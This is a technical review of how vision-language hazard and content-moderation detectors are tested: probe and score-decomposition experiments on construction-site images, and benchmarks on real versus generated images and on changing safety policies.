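Zhou digitally removed every worker from photographs of real sites, then made two versions of each scene by pasting one worker back in, near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. Most of the first attempts failed a manual check, usually because the worker was too small to identify. The final set has 355 pairs, although the two batches that passed, of 80 and 271 pairs, add up to 351. Zhou edited both pictures in each pair the same way, which avoids the problem in SafetyPairs, where only the safe pictures were edited.

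Two open-weight vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to label each scene HAZARD or SAFE. Qwen flagged 85% of the near scenes but also 74% of the far ones, and InternVL flagged every scene. Qwen got both pictures right in only 47 of the 355 pairs, or 13%, well below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Distance made little difference, as Qwen still flagged 66% of scenes in the quarter of far scenes where the worker was furthest away.

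The scores behind those verdicts did change with the worker's position. The near scene scored higher than its far counterpart in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. Linear probes distinguished near from far even better. Zhou reports the probes' performance as AUROC, the chance that a random near scene scores higher than a random far one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
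|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's own score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of a probe on its internal numbers | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Far scenes called hazardous | 74% | 100% |

When testing a probe on a picture, Zhou kept both pictures in that pair out of the probe's training, so it could not succeed by recognising the scene. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the probes correctly detected a worker, an excavator and a safe distance. The relation probe was wrong in 47 and an object probe in 22. Most of the false alarms therefore seem to arise when Qwen decides whether the picture is harmful.

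Qwen recognised workers less reliably than the near-perfect object probes suggest. When asked directly, it confirmed that a worker was visible in only 55% of the far scenes, yet its written answers called 76% of those scenes hazardous. If both questions used the same images, Qwen gave a warning in at least 21% of the scenes without confirming a worker. This weakens Zhou's argument that a missed worker can't explain a false alarm because without a worker there is nothing to warn about.

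### Splitting the score into parts

Zhou describes the model's score with a simple equation:

S = b + Δr + ε.

S is the log-odds of HAZARD over SAFE, so the model flags a scene when S is above zero. The relation r is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score of the far scenes, Δ is the average increase when the worker moves close, and ε is the remaining variation between scenes.

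For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. An average far scene therefore scores 0.68, a 66% probability of HAZARD. Moving the worker close raises the score to 0.68 + 0.62 = 1.30, or 79%. The score moves in the right direction, but both scores are above zero, so both scenes are labelled HAZARD. The ratio b/Δ is 0.68 ÷ 0.62 = 1.1. For InternVL it is 8.03 ÷ 1.03 = 7.8, so the offset is nearly eight times as large as the effect of the relation.

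A third version of each scene, with no worker, helps show where the offset comes from. Each percentage is the share of images that a model called hazardous in its written answers.

| Scene | Qwen score | Qwen flagged | InternVL score | InternVL flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator, no worker | −0.79 | 11% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.68 | 76% | 8.03 | 100% |
| Worker near | 1.30 | 85% | 9.06 | 100% |

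Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into danger did. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2. Adding a worker should raise the score somewhat, since a scene without a worker can't endanger one. Qwen's error is that the worker's presence alone raises the score above zero.

InternVL's error is different, because it flagged every scene before the worker was added. It also flagged 92% of unedited photographs showing only an excavator and 52% of those showing only a worker. InternVL seems more likely to be applying a rule about a single concept, or responding to the wording of the question, than reacting to the pair. Pasting a traffic cone into the scenes instead of a worker would show whether Qwen reacts to workers or to any added object.

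A higher threshold cancels the offset, so a large b/Δ doesn't by itself make the relation useless. For Qwen, the midpoint between the two averages is 0.68 + 0.31 = 0.99. After that correction, accuracy is limited by the size of Δ compared with the scatter, ε. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the AUROCs imply that the best threshold would give about 63% correct verdicts for Qwen and 60% for InternVL. Zhou measured 65% for Qwen on slightly lower-resolution images, well below the relation probe's 75%.

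### Which corrections worked

Zhou tried to find a part of Qwen that causes the false alarms and switch it off. Attention heads are the components that move information between parts of the input. Disabling the eight heads most associated with the relation reduced the difference between near and far scenes by 11% and left the far scores unchanged. Pushing Qwen's internal numbers away from a direction associated with false alarms raised specificity, the share of safe scenes passed, by only 0.3 points. None of 101 tests on single neurons met Zhou's criteria either.

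One early search raised Qwen's specificity by 15 points, but it also raised the model's miss rate on dangerous scenes by 10 points. Raising the threshold would have had the same effect. Comparing any proposed repair with a threshold change is a useful check, since lowering every score reduces false alarms.

Deleting words from the question made Qwen's answers worse. Without the words for the worker and the excavator, Qwen flagged every far scene. Without any of the task words, it answered HAZARD for every picture. The full wording was therefore helping Qwen use the relation, but not enough to prevent the error.

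Only one correction clearly worked better than changing the threshold. It shifted Qwen's internal numbers towards a SAFE answer only when the relation probe indicated a distant worker.

| Qwen2.5-VL | Dangerous scenes flagged | Safe scenes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 22% |
| Higher threshold | 78% | 36% |
| Correction switched by the probe | 78% | 58% |

The reported rise in specificity from 0.36 to 0.58 is the correction's gain over a higher threshold that flags the same share of dangerous scenes. Compared with the unmodified model, the correction raised specificity from 0.22 to 0.58 but missed eight percentage points more of the dangerous scenes. Applying the same correction to every scene had little or no advantage over changing the threshold, so the benefit came from the probe. No version of the correction changed any of InternVL's answers, because that model's offset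 was too large.

This supports the view that the relation was available to the model but underused. It is less convincing as a repair, because the probe was trained on hundreds of labelled near and far scenes. Using the probe's output directly gave 75% balanced accuracy, compared with 67% for the corrected model.

The probe also failed on unedited photographs. Zhou tested it on 140 of them, half with a worker inside an excavator's operating radius and half with a worker at a safe distance from an excavator. Its AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. The object probes still worked, and a probe for generally hazardous-looking scenes had an AUROC of 0.79. Qwen itself flagged 93% of the dangerous photographs and passed only 11% of the safe ones.

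The cause of the false alarms on real photographs is unsettled. Qwen may encode the relation in a form that the probe, trained on one pasted worker moving along level ground, couldn't detect. Or it may not encode the relation reliably in scenes with several workers, odd viewpoints and partly hidden machines, in which case the failure comes before the decision. The labels also differ, because people judged the operating radius in the photographs, while the labels for the edited pairs were based on distance in the image. Training a new probe on labelled photographs and testing it on photographs from other sites would help to decide between these explanations.

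### From building sites to content moderation

The experiment shows that a vision-language model can encode a relation between objects while its output still depends mainly on which objects are present. A moderation model could fail in the same way on an image of a child and a bottle. MCCU-VLM, the explanatory model that Zhang and colleagues trained, is built on an earlier Qwen model. The experiment's numbers are unlikely to carry over to moderation models.

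The error may even reverse direction. The same Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged only 37% of the unsafe images in SafetyPairs, so it missed harms instead of raising too many alarms. In Zhou's equation, its average score for those images was probably below zero. The offset depends on the question as well as the model. Zhou's prompt named the worker, the excavator and the danger, while a moderation policy covers many categories and may mention neither a child nor a bottle.

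Moderation also depends on relations other than distance. A child may sit beside a bottle without drinking, or drink from a glass while the bottle is across the room. In "mosque and pig", the harm is an insult that viewers recognise from religious and social knowledge. No measurement of the picture would capture that insult, and a probe for who holds what would not detect it either.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) suggests an earlier failure. It used linear probes to separate safe from unsafe requests inside vision-language models. The probes worked on text-only requests, but safe and unsafe requests that included an image remained mixed even in deep layers. Some of the probes were trained only on text, so they may have failed for the same reason as Zhou's did on real photographs. Still, a tester can't assume that a moderation model has the right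 information and just fails to use it.

Zhou's three-picture comparison is easier to transfer, since it works on any detector that outputs a score and doesn't require access to the model's internals. The tester needs three versions of a picture of a dinner table with wine, one with no child, one with a child who isn't drinking, and one with the child drinking. In an invented example, the log-odds of "unsafe" are −2.0, 0.5 and 0.9. The child's presence adds 2.5 and the drinking only 0.4, so the detector flags the ordinary dinner almost as confidently as the harmful one. A similar average over many tables and families would show that the detector relies on the pairing of child and wine. The tester would then need a probe to find out whether the drinking adds so little because the model barely represents who is drinking or because it gives that information little weight.

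## Testing on new image sources and new policies

A detector that can tell a child drinking wine from a family dinner, and can make similar distinctions for object pairs it never trained on, can still fail on a new kind of picture or under a new policy. These two changes test for different shortcuts. Replacing a photograph with a generated picture of the same scene leaves the correct verdict unchanged, so a detector that changes its verdict was relying on the style of the image, such as its texture or layout. Changing the policy may change the correct verdict for the same picture, but a detector that has memorised a fixed list of forbidden things will keep its old verdict.

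### Real and generated images

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench partly to measure the effect of the image source. It contains 5,060 images from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images, and 5,086 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They searched both sources for keywords from 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy, then labelled the results themselves. They agreed only moderately on the labels (0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect), so some of the detector errors they count are probably disputable.

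They tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V). The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Detector | Trained on | Category | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | not stated | Sexual | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| NSFW Detector | real images | Sexual | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| NudeNet | real images | Sexual | 65.0% | 59.6% |
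| Q16 | real images | Violence | 69.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4V | not stated | Violence | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| MultiHeaded | generated images | Sexual | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| MultiHeaded | generated images | Violence | 24.7% | 53.3% |

Generated images were harder than real ones only for some classifiers and categories. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did much better on them than on real ones. Q16 was trained on real images, and its F1 on generated images was lower in five of its nine categories and higher in the other four. It dropped from 64% to 34% on hateful images and rose from 63% to 84% on shocking ones.

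The share of unsafe images also differs between the two halves of UnsafeBench, at 36% for real images and 44% for generated ones. A classifier that flagged every image would therefore score an F1 of 53% on the real half and 61% on the generated half. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 71% on both, so it must have made somewhat more errors on the generated images. The share of unsafe images may differ more within individual categories, so the table's comparisons are approximate.

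Qu and colleagues noticed that detectors often missed generated images that showed harm in an artistic style or combined several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the misses, they took realistic unsafe images that the detectors had classified correctly and used Stable Diffusion to repaint them as oil paintings, at six strengths. They also rearranged each image into grids of three sizes. After they discarded images whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The detectors generally missed more variants as the style became stronger or the grid larger.

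This experiment starts from images that the detectors got right, so changing them could only lower the score. The steady decline with stronger changes is better evidence than the drop itself, but 17 originals are too few to show how large the effect is.

Artistic style can also affect whether an image counts as unsafe. Qu and colleagues labelled images by their content, so a painting of a nude counted as unsafe if a photograph of the same scene did. Under a policy that exempts classical art, a classical painting of that scene would be safe. A tester needs to check the policy before calling a detector's reaction to paintings a shortcut.

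### How Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision

In response to these results, Qu and colleagues trained PerspectiveVision, the detector whose recall was 15 points lower on new object pairs in the TwoHamsters experiment. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench, including both real and generated images. Each training prompt listed the categories to check, but they shuffled the list and left out some irrelevant categories so that the model could not rely on a fixed order.

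They also changed some labels by pairing an unsafe image with a second prompt that listed only categories the image did not violate, which made "safe" the correct answer. A violent picture, for example, is labelled safe if the prompt lists only spam and deception. The model therefore had to use the list as well as the image.

The next table compares PerspectiveVision with two ways of adapting CLIP to the same training data. The averages over the other datasets are recalculated because three of the four published averages don't match the individual scores.

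| Detector | F1, UnsafeBench test images | F1, average of five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with linear classifiers | 85.9% | 70.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| CLIP with learned prompts | 68.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4V, not fine-tuned | 71.7% | 78.9% |

Of the detectors tested, the linear classifiers scored highest on images from the source they trained on and lowest on images from other sources. A developer who picked a detector by its score on the training source would therefore have chosen a linear classifier, despite its poor transfer.

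PerspectiveVision's advantage over GPT-4V was largest on MultiHeaded's dataset of generated images, where it scored 67.5% against 57.7%. Qu and colleagues credit the generated images in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP detector with learned prompts trained on the same images and scored only 50%. Training a copy of PerspectiveVision without the generated images would directly test their effect. PerspectiveVision's developers also ran the comparison themselves, and most of them had worked on MultiHeaded and its dataset.

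### Newer generators

Most of the Lexica images came from versions of Stable Diffusion that predate 2025, so UnsafeBench provides little evidence of how detectors handle images from current generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* covers seven newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and several multimodal language models that generate images. It checks three safety classifiers against human labels using only generated images, so it doesn't show how the classifiers compare on photographs.

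The same paper shows another way the generator affects a test. On 50 prompts with complex language, 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, with garbled text or meaningless patterns. Janus Pro, one of the multimodal models, produced no damaged pictures. The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, which was usually reasonable because they showed nothing recognisable. If a tester labels each picture by its prompt, these pictures count as missed harms, so the detector's recall may rise with a better generator even though the detector has not changed.

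Different generators also seem to leave different traces in their pictures. The paper reports that training on pictures from one multimodal model improved detectors of fake images, but that the improvement carried over poorly to pictures from other models. A safety detector could also depend on such traces. A tester should therefore hold out all the pictures from at least one generator, not just some from each.

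### A detector trained on TwoHamsters may not work on photographs

Zhang and colleagues made the TwoHamsters pictures with image generators, and the HarmfulCmb pictures are also generated, so results on these sets don't show how well MCCU-ViT works on photographs. Its auxiliary training data may have included photographs, but it still needs testing on them. MultiHeaded's results are a reason for concern. It has a similar design and was trained only on generated images, and its F1 on real violent images was less than half its F1 on generated ones.

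Auxiliary photographs could introduce a new shortcut. The safe and unsafe pictures in TwoHamsters are all generated, so their source doesn't predict the label. If a developer adds 10,000 ordinary photographs, all labelled "safe", then every photograph in the training set is safe, and the detector can lower the score of anything that looks like a photograph without making any training errors. It might then classify a real photograph of a child drinking wine as safe.

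A tester can check for this with a photograph and a generated picture of each scene, the child drinking and the family dinner. A detector that has learned the harmful relation flags both pictures of the child drinking and passes both pictures of the dinner. A detector that flags only the generated picture of the child drinking may recognise the harm in generated pictures but not in photographs. The tester can stage the photographs with actors, using grape juice instead of alcohol.

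### Training on one policy and testing on another

GPT-4V's results on UnsafeBench depended on the instructions. Its F1 was 61% when Qu and colleagues only asked whether an image was safe, and 68% to 71% when they defined the unsafe categories. Two benchmarks from 2026 go further by labelling the same images differently under different policies.

Piao and colleagues made the smaller one, SafeEditBench. They took unsafe images from the LlavaGuard test set and used Google's Nano Banana, an image-editing model, to replace or remove the unsafe part. People then labelled the 62 pairs under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows every image in the set, while the strictest, L5, forbids even kissing and classes 59% of the images as unsafe.

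Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time. The table gives accuracy for policy L1, under which no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other policies.

| Fine-tuned on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
| L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L4 | 63% | 15% | 41% | 74% | 58% |
| L5 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 73% | 84% |

The collapse after training on L1 proves little because every training label was "safe". The model learned to answer "safe" every time, and would have done so whatever the policy said. The other rows are more informative, and show real but much smaller losses. Training on L5 raised F1 on that policy by 14 points but lowered accuracy on L1 by seven, and training on L4 lowered F1 on L5 by 12. A model that flagged everything would score 74% on L5, compared with 70% for the untrained model.

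Piao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own verdicts are correct instead of training it to copy supplied answers. They compared their model, SafeGuard-VL, with QwenGuard, which was trained to copy answers from the same LlavaGuard data. QwenGuard averaged 33% across the five policies and SafeGuard-VL 46%, but the original Qwen model, with no safety training, averaged 49%. Adding edited image pairs to the training data raised SafeGuard-VL to just over 49%. Reinforcement learning avoided most of the damage from fine-tuning, but made the model hardly any better at following a new policy. The test had about 120 images, so a difference of one point is too small to matter.

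### The same picture with a different correct answer

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, with 2,000 combinations of image and policy drawn from only 265 images. All but three of the images are allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. A detector that ignores the policy gives each of these images the same verdict every time, so it can't be right under all the policies.

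Song and colleagues produced the labels by having three vision-language models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows alcohol or someone consuming a substance. They then took the majority answer and applied written rules to it. A policy for a family-friendly site might block tobacco and allow alcohol. Each prompt contains one policy for each of seven kinds of harm, and an image is labelled unsafe if any of the seven blocks it.

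They score models with the Policy Shift Score (PSS), which resembles the pair score for matched pictures, except that the policy changes instead of the picture. For each image and kind of harm, they take every pair of prompts with opposite correct answers and calculate the share in which the model gets both right. PSS is the average of these shares:

PSS = (1 ÷ G) × Σ (pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs in the group),

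where G is the number of groups. A memorised list of forbidden objects scores zero, and coin tosses score at most 25% on average. Flagging everything also scores zero, though its F1 would be 67%, because half of the correct answers are "unsafe".

Song and colleagues trained their own detector, PolicyShiftGuard, on 16 of the policies and kept 12 others for testing. Only PolicyShiftGuard had trained on the "familiar" policies in the table.

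| Model | F1, familiar policies | F1, new policies | PSS, familiar | PSS, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 74% | 45% | 56% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage only | 88% | 58% | 83% | 58% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 87% | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86% | 48% | 79% | 51% |

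After the first stage of training, the 7B model's F1 was 30 points lower on new policies than on familiar ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did no worse on the new policies, so the drop is probably not just because those policies are harder.

The second stage used 14 further policies, in pairs that give opposite answers for the same image. For each pair, the training adds a penalty,

penalty = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)]),

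where s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the gap it should reach. If m is 1 and an image scores 2.0 under the policy that blocks it and 1.7 under the one that allows it, the penalty is 0.7. Raising both scores equally doesn't reduce the penalty, so the model has to respond to the difference between the policies.

This stage recovered nine points of F1 and 13 points of PSS on new policies for the 7B model, but lowered its PSS on familiar ones by nine points. The 3B model barely improved on new policies. When Song and colleagues used the same varied extra prompts without the penalty, the 7B model's average F1 fell to 59%, from 73% after the first stage.

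Song and colleagues report that PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best average F1, at 77%. Its lead comes from the policies it trained on. On new policies, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher F1 and higher accuracy (78% against 70%), though a lower PSS. The developers tested the model on their own benchmark, where the training and test labels come from the same process. The model's 62% on SafeEditBench, which another group made, is better evidence. The Qwen model it started from scored 49% on that benchmark.

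### What changing the policy leaves untested

A detector can follow a changing policy and still respond only to objects. It could recognise a wine bottle, read whether the policy forbids alcohol, and answer accordingly. Testing with different policies rules out the possibility that the detector relies on a fixed list of forbidden things, but not that it gets a new list from each policy.

The next table illustrates this by applying policies to three invented pictures. The first three policies are from PolicyShiftBench's rules for regulated goods. The last policy is not in the benchmark.

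| Picture | Mainstream social site | Online pharmacy | Children's channel | No minors drinking alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child drinks wine | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| The parents drink wine and the child has milk | pass | flag | flag | pass |
| A wine bottle stands on the table and nobody drinks | pass | pass | flag | pass |

The pharmacy's rule blocks any act of consumption, so a detector must recognise that somebody is drinking. But none of the benchmark's rules for regulated goods depends on who is drinking, so the first two pictures get the same verdict under all of them. Only the added policy gives them different verdicts. Even then, a detector might match the words "minors" and "alcohol" to a child and a bottle, and wrongly flag the parents' dinner. It would then be relying on an object pair taken from the policy rather than one it had memorised.

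A stronger test changes both the policy and the picture. A detector that gives the right answer for all three pictures under all four policies has used the policy and responded to who is drinking, or to something closely linked to who is drinking. The tester should repeat this with object pairs absent from training, because PolicyShiftBench's split holds out policies but not combinations of objects.

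*SingGuard* tests another kind of policy change, adding or removing rules when the model is used. Its developers, at Ant Group, compared their model with Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 examples. When a new rule made safe content unsafe, SingGuard's accuracy in its slow reasoning mode was 57%, against 38% for Qwen. When a change made unsafe content safe, SingGuard scored 72% and Qwen 74%. SingGuard's training helped it enforce new prohibitions but not drop old ones.

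### Results by type of harm

The SingGuard team also tested detectors on six sets of images without any accompanying text. The table gives F1 for five of the models.

| Image set | LlamaGuard3-Vision | Llama Guard 4 | LlavaGuard | GPT-5.1 | SingGuard-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 43% | 49% | 58% | 54% | 80% |
| Sexual images | 83% | 85% | 87% | 86% | 92% |
| Hateful memes | 65% | 67% | 66% | 88% | 85% |
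| Weapons | 0.25% | 66% | 92% | 87% | 98% |
| Crime scenes | 72% | 62% | 67% | 84% | 94% |
| Violence | 19% | 67% | 99% | 88% | 100% |
| Average | 47% | 66% | 78% | 81% | 91% |

LlamaGuard3-Vision averaged 47% and scored 83% on sexual images, but its F1 on weapons was 0.0025. If every weapon image it flagged really was unsafe, it caught about one in 800 of the unsafe weapon images. An operator who needed to block pictures of guns would learn almost nothing about how well the model does that from its average or its score on sexual images.

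LlamaGuard3-Vision's score could have collapsed because the input was unfamiliar, because its policy differs from the test's, or because it failed to recognise the weapon. Meta built the model to check conversations about images, but this test gave it images alone. Its policy may also allow a plain picture of a gun that the test labels unsafe. Probes for weapons, and tests with the same pictures inside a conversation, would help to separate these explanations.

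SingGuard's scores warrant some caution because its developers ran the test and trained the model partly on UnsafeBench's training images. Its perfect score on violence may also reflect an easy test set, since a smaller SingGuard, a larger SingGuard and LLaVAShield, a detector from another group, all matched it. The weapon, crime-scene and violence sets draw on several public collections. If the violent pictures came from one collection and the safe ones from another, a detector could tell them apart by image style. A tester can check for this by comparing false alarms on safe pictures from each collection.
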